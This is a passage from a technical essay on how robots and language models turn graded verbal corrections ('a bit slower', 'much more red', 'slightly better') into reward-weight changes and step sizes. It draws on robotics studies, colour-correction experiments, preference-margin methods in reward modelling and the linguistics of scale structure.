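| Arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Car, one cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Car, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Car, three lanes with another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Car, four lanes with several cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The paper's abstract reports that error fell by over 70%. Compared with pushes alone, it fell that much only in the two simplest driving scenes. It fell by 56% for the arm, and by 23% and 35% in the scenes with other cars. Even the vaguest sentence reduced error substantially, and specific wording reduced it further. In the driving scenes, the average error was 0.514 with no words, 0.277 with "Be careful." and 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone."

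In simulation, a version that left the push out of the final formula did about as well as the full method, but its language model still received information about what the push had changed. When the researchers withheld that information, the error rose considerably in both simulators, because the model couldn't identify which feature phrases like "Careful!" referred to. Much of the information that seemed to come from the words therefore came from the push.

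Fifteen non-experts then used a steering wheel, pedals and speech to teach a simulated car. They watched the driving style they were to teach, corrected the car and then watched what it had learned. QuickLAP had a lower error than pushes alone (p = 0.040) or the version without the push in its formula (p = 0.015), and participants preferred it to both. They found it more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

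The version that relied on language did worse with these drivers because they often spoke indirectly. Some said "move to the right lane", but the car's features measured how well it stayed centred in a lane, not which lane it was in. When the language model outputs low confidence in such a case, QuickLAP relies more on the steering. One driver said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and combining the two signals prevented the harmful update that steering alone would have caused.

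None of the simulated sentences was about speed, and every driver was trying to teach a style the researchers had chosen. The results are good evidence that words help a robot work out which weight a push concerns, but much weaker evidence that a language model can choose the right size for a shift in response to "a bit slower".

The car's speed feature shows why the size is difficult. It is:

1 − ((v − v_target) / v_target)²

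This feature is highest when the speed v equals v_target, which the designers set in advance. Raising its weight holds the car closer to that speed, and lowering it gives the other features more influence, but neither change moves the peak. A driver who prefers to go 20% slower than v_target can't teach the car this by changing the weight. The arm's speed feature has the opposite problem, because it increases with speed and has no target.

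### A penalty on speed has no target

Suppose speed is the only thing that matters, and the reward is:

R = −wv

Here w is a single number, the penalty for each metre per second. The best speed is the arm's lowest possible speed if w is positive and its highest if w is negative. Changing w from 1 to 2, or to 200, doesn't change what the arm does, but changing it from −0.1 to 0.1 switches the arm from its highest speed to its lowest. No value of w makes 0.6 m/s the best speed. Adding features that are linear in speed doesn't help, because a sum of straight lines is another straight line.

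A reward with a target looks different:

R = −(v − v\*)²

This reward is highest at v\*, the target degree, and falls on both sides. At 0.8 m/s its slope is −2(0.8 − v\*), so slowing down raises the reward only if v\* is below 0.8. The robot can therefore conclude from "slower" only that v\* is below 0.8 m/s.

A direction shows which way the reward increases from where the robot is now, but not where the increase stops, as a target would. The phrase vectors of Yang and colleagues also give only a direction.

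### Giving a linear learner a target

A weighted sum can represent a target if it has the right features. Multiplying out the square gives:

−(v − v\*)² = −v² + 2v\* · v − (v\*)²

The last term is the same at every speed, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice. What remains is a weighted sum of two features, v and v², with weights of 2v\* and −1. The reward is curved in speed but still linear in the weights, which is all the update rule requires. More generally, if the weight on v is a and the weight on v² is −b, with b positive, the best speed is:

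v\* = a / 2b

Weights of 1.6 and −1 therefore give a target of 0.8 m/s, and weights of 1.2 and −1 give 0.6 m/s.

The robot can learn such a target with the rule for pushes. Suppose the arm starts at 0.8 m/s and the user holds it back to 0.6. The change in v is −0.2 and the change in v² is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. With α = 1, the weights become 1.4 and −1.28, which gives a target of about 0.55 m/s. This is too slow, so the user pushes the arm back up to 0.6, and the next update gives 0.596 m/s. The updates shrink as the arm approaches the right speed, because each push shows the robot what speed the user wants. The word "slower" would have given the sign of the first change but not its size.

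Someone still has to add v² to the list of features. The language model in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* probably wouldn't add it, because it adds a feature only if it classifies the correction as not covered by the existing ones, and "speed" seems to cover "slower".

A language model can also add a target that nobody wanted. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a model wrote a reward for a simulated walker from a prompt that included constants for standing height and walking speed. It correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and height as the features, but its reward penalized the walker for moving faster than 1 m/s or standing taller than 1.2 m, both of which the task allows. Penalizing the cup for moving slower than v\* would be the same kind of error if the user only wants it to stay below some speed.

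### A 25% change in speed and a 78% change in weight

A target can also arise from two penalties that pull in opposite directions, as in the first cup example. Over a fixed distance, duration is proportional to 1/v, so a reward that penalises both speed and duration has the form:

R = −wv − c/v

Here w is the penalty on speed, and c combines the penalty on duration with the length of the path. If the arm can move at any speed, the best one is where the derivative is zero:

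dR/dv = −w + c/v² = 0

v² = c/w

v = √(c/w)

The second derivative, −2c/v³, is negative, so this is a maximum. (The weights of −20 and −5 in the first table give 0.6 m/s when there are only three speeds to choose from, but about 0.55 m/s when the arm can take any speed, so this example uses new numbers.)

Let c = 0.64 and w = 1. The best speed is √0.64 = 0.8 m/s, the speed the user has just seen. To make 0.6 m/s the best speed, w has to be 0.64 / 0.36, or about 1.78. Lowering the speed by 25% therefore requires raising the weight by 78%.

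The relation isn't constant either. Each further reduction of 0.1 m/s needs a larger increase in the weight than the one before:

| Best speed | Weight w | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 1.00 | |
| 0.7 m/s | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 m/s | 4.00 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 m/s | 7.11 | 3.11 |

Raising w by 0.78 slows the arm by 0.2 m/s if it starts at 0.8 m/s, but by only about 0.03 m/s if it starts at 0.4 m/s. Lowering w by the same amount is dangerous. If the user had said "a bit faster" while the arm was carrying a full cup at 0.8 m/s, and the robot had lowered w by 0.78, the best speed would have been about 1.7 m/s.

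If the mask selects only speed, the three QuickLAP updates for the cup would raise w to 1.20, 1.35 and 1.50. The arm would then move at 0.73, 0.69 or 0.65 m/s. All three speeds are too fast, even though the user physically slowed the arm to 0.6 m/s.

### Asking a language model for a weight

A language model that has to propose a weight shift directly must therefore estimate how much slower the user wants the arm to go, and separately work out what weight would produce that speed. The first depends on language and people, and the second on the reward function and the planner. If the model estimates the desired speed exactly but then raises the weight by 25%, the arm would slow to about 0.72 m/s, less than half of the intended change.

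The right shift depends on the form of the reward. For the same 25% reduction in speed:

| Reward | Change needed |
|---|---|
| av − bv² | lower a by 25% |
| −wv − c/v | raise w by 78% |
| −wv² − c/v | raise w by 137% |

How much the arm slows also depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward. If w and c were both twice as large, the arm would still start at 0.8 m/s, but adding 0.78 to w would slow it only to 0.68 m/s.

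Abi Nader and colleagues give their model the current weights, short descriptions of the features and the changes the push caused. They don't tell it how the car or arm would behave with different weights. A current model could easily solve for w if the prompt contained the whole reward formula. Without that information, better reasoning doesn't help much, because the same words and visible behaviour are compatible with many different correct shifts.

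A designer can avoid the problem by asking the model for a speed instead. If the model outputs "0.6 m/s", a program can calculate w = c/v² = 1.78. This also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a person can judge whether 0.6 m/s is a sensible reading of "a bit slower" but not whether +0.78 is. Changing the weight would still affect other deliveries that use it.

Most planners don't have a formula this simple, but a robot can try out weights in its planner before it moves. At w = 1, a small test would show that the speed falls by about 0.4 m/s for each unit of weight, so raising the weight by 0.5 should bring the speed to 0.6 m/s. The resulting speed is 0.65 m/s, and measuring the slope again and correcting once more brings it to 0.606 m/s. Losey and colleagues left out this slope to save time.

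*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar loop in a racing game. OpenAI's o3 model chose weights for rewards such as driving fast and staying on the track. The researchers trained a driver with those weights, measured its success rate, its speed and how often it left the road, and gave the results back to the model. The first weights, chosen without any measurements, produced a driver that completed 12.4% of its laps. The completion rate rose to 73.6% after one round of feedback, fell to 62.0% in the next round and reached 80.4% by the fifth.

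A human expert who received the same kind of figures started with a 0% success rate and reached 93.6% in the fourth round, but when the expert changed the weights again, the rate fell to 26.0%. So even a specialist with four rounds of results couldn't reliably predict what a new set of weights would do. This was one racing task, where every round involves training a new driver. For the cup, a round might only mean planning one more path.

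The racing loop worked because it had a clear goal from the start, which was to finish the lap as fast as possible without leaving the track. The robot with the cup can find the weight for 0.6 m/s or 0.7 m/s in the same way, but the user hasn't mentioned either speed.

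## How far to move: step size and degree modifiers

The degree modifier "a bit" is the only part of "a bit slower" that concerns the size of the change. If the next delivery travels at 0.8 − k metres per second, "slower" requires only that k is above zero. A modifier narrows the range:

a bit slower: 0 < k ≤ s(C)

much slower: k ≥ l(C)

Here s(C) is the largest difference that counts as small in the context C, and l(C) is the smallest difference that counts as large. "Slower" doesn't depend on what counts as slow, but "a bit slower" does depend on what counts as a small difference. Slowing down by 0.2 m/s is almost nothing for a lorry, but it takes a quarter off the cup's speed of 0.8 m/s. Even a robot that knew s(C) would have a range of speeds to choose from. If s(C) is 0.25 m/s, every speed from 0.55 m/s to just under 0.8 m/s is a bit slower.

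Kennedy and McNally, who classified gradable adjectives by their scales, argue that a modifier's meaning depends partly on whether the adjective's scale has a natural end.

### Adverbs as multipliers

An old proposal in psychology gives each modifier a number. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, looked for a law that predicts the strength of a phrase from the strengths of its words. He proposed that some adverbs multiply the psychological value of an adjective:

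value("slightly pleasant") = m("slightly") × value("pleasant")

Data from an earlier study supported the law, and he developed it further in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, a 1959 article based on surveys of how people judge such phrases. Each adverb has one multiplier, whichever adjective follows it. If, using invented values, "pleasant" is 2, "nasty" is −2, and the multipliers are 0.5 for "slightly" and 1.5 for "extremely", then "slightly pleasant" is 1, "extremely pleasant" is 3 and "extremely nasty" is −3.

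A designer could apply the same idea to corrections. If this user's plain "slower" usually means a change of 0.4 m/s, and "a bit" halves it, then "a bit slower" means 0.2 m/s. But Cliff's law doesn't provide the 0.4 m/s. His multipliers also describe how strong phrases with adjectives like "pleasant" seem, so they may not apply to differences in speed.

### Correcting a colour

Colours make the size of a change easy to measure. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test how far language models move their guesses after a correction. A model reads the name of a colour, such as "faded old rose", and guesses the colour. A program that knows the target colour then sends a correction, such as "Make it darker and more green", and the model guesses again without seeing the target.

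The experiment measures the difference between two colours using a form of Delta-E, the straight-line distance between them in CIELAB coordinates (lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow). Over 1,000 colour names, three corrections reduced the average distance between Qwen3-14B's guesses and the targets from 42.3 to 22.2 units, but only 38 of the final guesses were within 5 units. Some improvement was to be expected, since every correction adds information about the target. The starting distances also exaggerate the model's mistakes, because the source records one person's colour for each name, and a name like "dreamy kiss" has no single correct colour.

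The corrections in the game contained no modifiers, so the team tested modifiers separately. They gave Qwen a starting colour and asked it to change one property, as in "make it somewhat more red". When the prompt explained which way each coordinate runs, Qwen moved in the requested direction in all 288 tests. It also made a larger change for the stronger modifier in 210 of 216 comparisons.

The sizes of the changes were much less regular. These are the median steps from 12 starting colours, with the ratio between "much" and "somewhat" added:

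| Direction | "a little" | "somewhat" | "much" | "much" ÷ "somewhat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 2.9 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 3.6 |
| Darker | 4.0 | 10.0 | 30.1 | 3.0 |
| More red | 1.1 | 5.1 | 75.8 | 15.0 |
| More green | 1.3 | 6.6 | 30.0 | 4.5 |
| More yellow | 4.5 | 7.4 | 54.3 | 7.4 |
| More blue | 4.9 | 10.1 | 48.1 | 4.8 |

The last column ranges from 3 to 15, whereas it would be constant if each modifier were a fixed multiplier. Part of the variation arises because large steps often led to colours that a screen can't show, which the program replaced with nearby ones. A second run with 32 other starting colours gave median redward steps of about 1.1, 6.8 and 76.3 units. "Much more red" moved the colour about eleven times as far as "somewhat more red", and Qwen had no phrase for a step between the two.

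### When a correctly directed step does harm

On a single scale, let g be the remaining gap to the target and u the size of a step in the right direction. The error is g before the step and |g − u| afterwards. If u is at most g, the error shrinks to g − u. If u is larger than g, the step passes the target and the new error is u − g, which is worse than the original error when:

u − g > g, or u > 2g

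A step in the right direction does harm when it is more than twice the remaining gap.

Suppose the target is 24 units redder than the current colour. A move of more than 48 units towards red would then leave the colour farther from the target than it started. "Much more red" typically moves Qwen by 76.3 units, which overshoots the target by 52.3 units and more than doubles the original distance. "Somewhat more red" moves it by 6.8 units, a weak correction that still reduces the distance to 17.2 units.

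With several properties, the step may also point partly the wrong way. If the angle between the step and the true correction is θ, the step helps only if:

u < 2g · cos θ

At an angle of 60 degrees, cos θ is one half, so the step has to be shorter than the gap. The limit also shrinks as the guess improves. One colour in the game, "dull toy red", started only 2.4 units from its target. A valid correction then moved it between 28 and 47 units farther away, depending on the format of the model's answer.

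For the cup, the gap is 0.2 m/s, so a step of more than 0.4 m/s leaves the speed farther from the target than before. The 0.5 m/s step in the earlier example with latent vectors exceeded this limit.

The factor of two assumes that a delivery 0.1 m/s too slow is as bad as one 0.1 m/s too fast. But delivery time rises steeply at low speeds, so under a reward of the form −wv − c/v that peaks at 0.6 m/s, 0.8 m/s scores the same as 0.45 m/s. The limit is then a step of 0.35 m/s.

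A robot doesn't know g, but the condition still helps it choose a step. If the robot interprets "a bit slower" as 0.2 m/s, it makes things worse only for users who wanted a change of less than 0.1 m/s. Smaller steps are safer, but the user may have to make more corrections.

### Matching the words to the listener

Loyola and colleagues looked for a way to avoid harmful steps without retraining the model. They changed the program that gives the corrections. It first measures the median step that each phrase produces in each direction. When it later has to correct a colour, it picks the modifier whose median step is closest to the remaining gap:

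q* = the phrase q that minimises |m(d, q) − g|

Here m(d, q) is the median step for phrase q in direction d. For a gap of 24 units towards red, the median for "somewhat" is off by 17.2 units and the median for "much" by 52.3, so the program outputs "somewhat more red". With these medians, it would switch to "much" only for gaps above about 42 units.

The team compared this rule with a fixed one that used "a little" for gaps below 9 units, "somewhat" from 9 to 18 and "much" from 18 upwards. The test used 128 new starting colours, with targets 6, 12 or 24 units away along one coordinate. Each model made a single change. The table shows the average distance from the target afterwards:

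| Instruction | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 11.91 | 8.36 |
| Modifier chosen by the fixed rule | 12.36 | 11.06 |
| Modifier chosen by measured steps | 6.86 | 5.89 |
| Exact number of units | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Leaving every colour unchanged would have given an average error of roughly 14, and Qwen with the fixed rule did only slightly better. Calibration cut the error by almost half for both models.

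On average, modifiers chosen by the fixed rule were no better than no modifier. For Qwen the difference was too small to be clear, and for Gemma the modifiers increased the average error by 2.7 units. However, they brought more of Gemma's colours within 5 units of the target (1,400, compared with 924 for the direction alone). The fixed rule worked well for most corrections but very badly for some, and the bad ones had the most effect on the average.

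Calibration mostly removed those bad cases. The number of corrections that increased the error fell from 318 to 58 for Qwen and from 333 to 75 for Gemma. In both models, calibration reduced the average error by about 18 units for targets 24 units away, but it made no difference at 12 units and a difference of less than one unit at 6 units. In about two thirds of Qwen's cases, both rules had chosen the same words and the model gave the same answer, so the median difference between the rules was zero. Gemma's median difference was also zero, and the number of its colours within 5 units hardly changed.

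A smaller test allowed Qwen up to five corrections per colour. With calibrated modifiers, it came within 5 units of the target in 192 of 200 cases, compared with 148 when the program gave only directions, and it needed about a third fewer revisions. All eight failures involved requests for a much lighter or greener colour, where other properties had drifted and the program never corrected them.

All of this depends on a speaker who knows the exact target and has measured how the listener responds. A person with a cup of coffee has neither advantage, but may adjust informally. Someone who has seen "much slower" bring the arm almost to a stop will probably say "a bit" next time. Conversely, the robot needs to learn what *this user* means by "a bit". The medians in *ColorRef* measure how far a model moves in response to a phrase, not how far people want it to move.

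### Ten intensity words and five amounts

With three modifiers, Qwen nearly always got the order right. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten, from "slightly" to "drastically", on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model managed a simulated team whose working time had to add up to 100% across three tasks. It responded to requests such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" by setting a percentage. Tabach ran each request 30 times.

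The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and the stronger words gave 60, 65 or 70%. The answers still followed the expected order fairly well (rank correlation 0.845). The low figure for "moderately" may come from its other sense, "with restraint". Tabach did not test the request without an intensity word, so 50% could be the model's answer to any request for more.

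In a second condition, the request also stated the current percentage, which ranged from 0 to 89%. The starting value now explained far more of the variation in the model's answers than the word did, with effect sizes of 0.782 and 0.079. Some of this gap is expected because the answers were final percentages rather than changes. A model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would also give very different answers for different starting values.

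The changes are better evidence. When the allocation started at 0 or 5%, the stronger words moved it about 40 points farther than the weaker ones. When it started at 50%, the difference was only 5 points, and when it started at 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Smaller steps make sense when there is less room to move, but a user at 75% could not get a larger change by choosing a stronger word.

When the allocation started at 89%, near the limit, the strong words "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs, and "dramatically" produced none in 29 of 30. The model usually replied that the percentages had to add up to 100. The weaker words still produced small increases, and "drastically" usually raised the allocation to about 91%. Two words that Tabach had placed in the same strength group therefore had different results.

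The pattern was similar when Tabach made the model's output more random. But the study tested only requests for increases, on one task, with one small model that newer ones have since replaced. Tabach chose the order of the words and did not compare the model with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as equal. The results show that this model produced fewer distinct amounts than there were words, but they don't show that it misunderstood the words.

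### Turning "slightly better" into a margin

Developers of language models already train reward functions on raters' judgments that one response is "slightly better" or "much better" than another. Like the slider of Wilde and colleagues, these degree modifiers measure a difference in quality rather than a change in behaviour. A delivery that is only a bit slower may be much better if it stops the coffee from spilling.

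*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on a family of language models from Meta, is an early example. Its raters chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". To use these labels, its developers subtracted a margin m from the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −log σ(R(A) − R(B) − m)

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give one set of margins that the Llama 2 team tried as 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest label to the weakest. With the reward gap of 1.5 between the deliveries at 0.6 and 0.8 m/s, the loss would be:

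| Label | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.20 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.47 |
| Better | 2 | 0.97 |
| Significantly better | 3 | 1.70 |

A stronger label produces a larger loss, so training pushes the two rewards farther apart.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released about 7,000 pairs of responses with the labels "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which they coded as 1, 2 and 3. They tried these numbers as margins and also as weights that multiply the whole loss:

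L = −m · log σ(R(A) − R(B))

Weighting has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times, and it doesn't require the reward gap to reach any particular size. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the ordinary loss and margins both reached 91.5%, while weights reached 92.7%. In this comparison, margins improved the results on safety but worsened them on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

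The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are a designer's choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a coding that gives "slightly better", "better" and "much better" weights of 1, 3 and 10, which makes "much" ten times "slightly" instead of three times.

Margins also don't capture the upper limit that "slightly" implies. With a margin of 1, the loss for "slightly better" keeps falling as the reward gap grows to 5 or 10, so the label effectively means "at least slightly better". A margin for "a bit slower" would have the same problem.

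Afsharrad and colleagues avoid both problems by learning the boundaries between labels from the data. In their model, the probability of a label depends on where the reward gap falls between two thresholds:

P(label k) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

Suppose "slightly better" covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" the range from 1.5 to 3, and "much better" everything above 3. A gap of 1.5 produces "slightly better" 23% of the time, "better" 32% and "much better" 18%. In the remaining 27% of cases, the rater sees no difference or prefers the other response. A gap of 10 would make "slightly better" very unlikely, so that label is evidence against large gaps as well as small ones.

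They trained three language models on the HelpSteer2 data and on a larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The best version of their method had the highest overall score in seven of twelve comparisons with other ways of using the labels, so its advantage in accuracy is modest, but it was clearly better at predicting the labels themselves. On new pairs, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The figures for a model trained with fixed margins were 16.1% and 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to its rewards.

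### Reward, confidence or rater style

Using a margin assumes that "much better" describes the size of a reward gap. A rater might also choose that label because they are more certain, or because they tend to use strong words. Some labels mix size with certainty, such as the single option "negligibly better / unsure" in *Llama 2*. A rater can be sure that two responses are nearly equal, or unsure about two that differ a lot.

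There is some evidence that raters are more confident in stronger preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal information. When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first called "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Raters also didn't repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences, so "much" doesn't mean that the rater is certain.

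Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used far more data in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They took pairs from HelpSteer3 that at least three people had judged, set one person's vote aside, and kept the cases in which everyone else preferred the same response. The person whose vote was set aside agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their preferences were weak on average, and in all 3,929 cases when they were stronger. A strong label therefore predicts that another rater will make the same choice.

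A large reward gap would produce the same result, however. Choices alone can't distinguish a larger gap from lower noise, and Khorasani and colleagues point out that their data on strength can't either. They therefore write the margin in two ways, with q as the amount of noise for a given question:

margin in units of reward: (gap − m) / q

margin in units of noise: gap / q − m

Suppose "much better" has a margin of 3 and the noise is 2. The score is positive for gaps above 3 in the first formula, but only for gaps above 6 in the second. The team trained language models with each version and used a separate reward model to evaluate the results. Margins in units of reward did better with the larger model, but each version won one of the two tests with the smaller model, so the experiments don't settle what the labels measure.

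Differences in how raters use degree words are a problem even when their preferences are the same. Suppose two users both have a reward gap of 1.5 between the slow and fast deliveries. One says "much better" for any gap above 1, and the other only for gaps above 3. With the margins from *Llama 2*, training would aim for a gap of at least 3 for the first user and a smaller one for the second.

Real raters differ in this way. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that when annotators scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, one gave the extreme scores in 10% of cases and another in 81%. They varied less when comparing two items, but they didn't rate how strongly they preferred one. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who listened to responses used narrower thresholds than people who read them, so a threshold learned from text would misclassify some preferences about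 audio.

Wang and colleagues found only moderate agreement on direction and strength in their raw labels (0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.878 after they discarded outlying votes and pairs without a clear winner. The labels also correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. But the same annotators had given those scores just before comparing the responses, so a tendency to give extreme answers could have produced both large score differences and strong preferences.

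Learned thresholds can correct for a habit that all raters share. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, their models did about as well on RewardBench as they had without the shift. But one set of thresholds for all raters can't correct for differences between them. RewardBench also tests only which response scores higher, not by how much.

*ResponseRank* (2025) infers preference strength from data recorded alongside raters' choices instead of asking raters for it. A designer then doesn't need to interpret "slightly" and "much", but still has to show that the recorded data track the reward gap and not something else about the rater.

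One way to test whether labels measure reward is to check whether they add up. Ratings of carefulness would have to add up too. The test requires comparisons of all three pairs among the same three responses, and existing datasets contain almost no such sets. Khorasani and colleagues found none in the HelpSteer2 training data and only one among the 22,756 questions in HelpSteer3. A designer who wants to treat "much better" as an amount of reward would first have to collect these comparisons, preferably with the same person judging all three pairs.

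## Scales with an end and scales without one

A path can get straighter only until it is straight, but "slower" has no such finishing point. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, explain differences of this kind by the structure of each adjective's scale. A scale may or may not have a lowest degree, and it may or may not have a highest one, which gives four types:

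| Scale | Lowest degree? | Highest degree? | Example pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | no | no | tall / short |
| Lower closed | yes | no | bent / straight |
| Upper closed | no | yes | pure / impure |
| Closed | yes | yes | full / empty |

Opposites share a scale, so the lowest degree of bend is also the highest degree of straightness. "Dirty" and "clean" work like "bent" and "straight", since there is a limit to how clean a table can be but no obvious limit to how dirty.

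### Testing for an end

"Completely" refers to the highest degree on an adjective's scale, so it sounds odd when the scale has none. People say "completely straight" but not "completely bent", "completely tall" or "completely short". "Slightly" tests for a lowest degree. *Interpreting Degree Semantics* (Wellwood, 2020) gives the examples "slightly bent", which sounds natural, and "slightly cheap", which sounds odd unless it means slightly *too* cheap. By the same reasoning, a user who calls the arm "slightly fast" probably means it should slow down a little.

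"Completely slow" and "completely fast" both sound odd, so speed, like height, seems to have a scale without an end. Lin reports that the linguists Hay, Kennedy and Levin also class "slow" and "long" as adjectives without a highest degree. The related verbs fit this classification. An arm that is slowing down has already slowed, but a robot straightening a pipe may not have straightened it yet.

The "completely" test can mislead, because people also use words like "totally" to mean "very". Kennedy and McNally separate the two uses by checking for a contradiction. A line can't be totally straight if it could be straighter, but one person can be totally intrigued by bowling and another even more intrigued.

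Word counts can also help show what kind of scale an adjective has. On Kennedy and McNally's analysis, "very" goes with adjectives whose standard depends on a comparison class, and "much" only with adjectives whose scale has a lowest degree. In about 100 million words of British English, they found "very worried" 192 times and "much worried" never, but "much needed" 211 times and "very needed" never. In *Learning about the Structure of Scales*, Syrett (2007) proposes that infants use statistical patterns like these to learn how adjectives differ. A designer could count the same pairings for adjectives that users are likely to say to a robot.

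### Where the standard falls, and what follows from a comparative

The scale for an adjective like "tall" has no end to serve as the standard, so the adjective needs a comparison class. Kennedy and McNally find no exceptions to this among open-scale adjectives. If the scale has an end, the standard is usually at that end. For example, a rod with any bend is bent, and only a rod with no bend is straight. Kennedy and McNally call adjectives with such a standard *absolute* and adjectives like "tall" *relative*.

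This default may exist partly because people prefer interpretations that depend less on context. Kennedy later stated a related principle, Interpretive Economy, which McNally (2017) summarises in *On the scalar properties and telicity of degree achievements*. Under this principle, an end that is part of a word's conventional meaning should take priority over any standard that only the context could determine. There seem to be exceptions, such as "quiet", which passes the test for an end because people can say "100% quiet", even though restaurants described as quiet are rarely silent.

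The position of the standard determines what a comparative entails:

| Statement | What follows about A | What follows about B |
|---|---|---|
| A is taller than B | nothing about whether A is tall | nothing about whether B is tall |
| A is slower than B | nothing about whether A is slow | nothing about whether B is slow |
| A is more bent than B | A is bent | nothing about whether B is bent |
| A is straighter than B | nothing about whether A is straight | B is not straight |
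| A is fuller than B | A is not empty | B is not full |

In a correction, B is the behaviour just shown and A is the next one, so "straighter" implies that the last path was not straight. The robot can use this to catch some misunderstandings. If it measures no deviation from a straight line and the user still says "straighter", the user probably means something else, such as the tilt of the cup.

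### Rewards and stopping rules

Each type of scale suggests a different reward and a different reason to stop:

| Correction | Reward | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| "straighter", "cleaner" | −e², where e is the distance from the end of the scale | e is within a tolerance, or the user is satisfied |
| "more bent", "dirtier" | −(b − b\*)², with b\* above zero | b reaches a target from the user or the task |
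| "slower", "taller" | −(v − v\*)² | v reaches a target from the user or the task |

**Straighter.** Suppose a robot arm swings 12 cm away from the direct line between the coffee machine and the user. If a path scores −e², where e is this distance in centimetres, this path scores −144 and a straight one would score 0. If the robot halves e after every "straighter", e goes from 12 to 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 cm. With a tolerance of 1 cm, the robot would finish after four corrections, or earlier if the user stopped asking.

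For "straighter", the lowest possible value of e is a reasonable goal, so the simpler reward −w·e would also work. Any positive w makes a straight path the best one. The same kind of penalty on speed was a mistake because it drove the arm to its lowest possible speed.

Other features can still keep the robot from reaching that goal. Perhaps the arm swings out to avoid a laptop, and its reward is:

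R = −we² − (12 − e)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives e = 12 / (1 + w). The four halvings therefore need weights of 1, 3, 7 and 15, and no finite weight makes the path completely straight. At some point the robot should mention the laptop instead of raising the weight again.

Now suppose the robot is bending a drinking straw for the cup, and the user, who wants an angle of 45°, says "more bent." At 5° the straw is already bent, but it is no easier to drink from. From the end of the scale, the robot can infer only that the target is above 0°.

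The robot tries 20°, and the user says "more bent". It tries 60°, and the user says "straighter". The target must therefore lie between 20° and 60°, so the robot tries the midpoint, 40°. Without the first correction, "straighter" would suggest aiming for 0°. If the target is 45°, 40° scores −25, compared with −225 for 60° and −2,025 for 0°. A robot should aim for the end of a scale only if the user's earlier corrections are consistent with it.

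The user with the cup who says "slower" wants 0.6 m/s. If the robot treated zero speed as the end of the scale and applied the halving rule for "straighter", it would first slow from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s. Both speeds are 0.2 m/s from the target, so both score −0.04. Another halving, to 0.2 m/s, would score −0.16, and the coffee would take six seconds to arrive.

### Why zero speed is not the goal

The scale for "slow" has no end, even though speed has a physical minimum. People don't describe a stationary arm as "completely slow". They use another adjective and call it "completely still". Kennedy and McNally note the same puzzle for "old" and "expensive", because ages and costs also start at zero. People don't describe something free as "completely inexpensive" either.

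Wellwood is wary of drawing conclusions about scales from judgements like these. If "cheap" is about cost, the cheapest possible thing is free, so a theory in which the scale has no end there conflicts with what we know about costs. The linguist Daniel Lassiter has similar doubts. Peter Klecha, another linguist, replies that a word's scale needn't match the one we would intuitively expect, and Kennedy also allows for a mismatch. Wellwood objects that if semantics describes only the world as people talk about it, we have nothing independent to test the theory against. Wellwood instead proposes that people interpret sentences in two stages, so that language and our beliefs about the world can differ.

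A robot's designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because everyone in it agrees that the phrases sound odd. But the designer needs to distinguish the speed the user wants from the lowest speed the arm can reach, which limits what the planner can choose.

The end of a scale can be a poor goal even when the language recognises it. Kennedy and McNally's examples include "completely safe" and "100% quiet", but a robot arm carrying hot coffee can be neither unless it stays switched off. For "safer" and "quieter", the end of the scale gives the direction of the correction, and the rest of the reward has to determine how far to go.

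### Full enough

People often use absolute adjectives for things that fall short of the end of the scale, calling a petrol tank full when it could take a little more, or a theatre empty when a few people are there. Lee and Kurumada point out that a cup can count as full at 90% at the dinner table, and that a glass at 70% is very full if it contains wine but not if it contains water. One could conclude that "full" is as relative as "tall".

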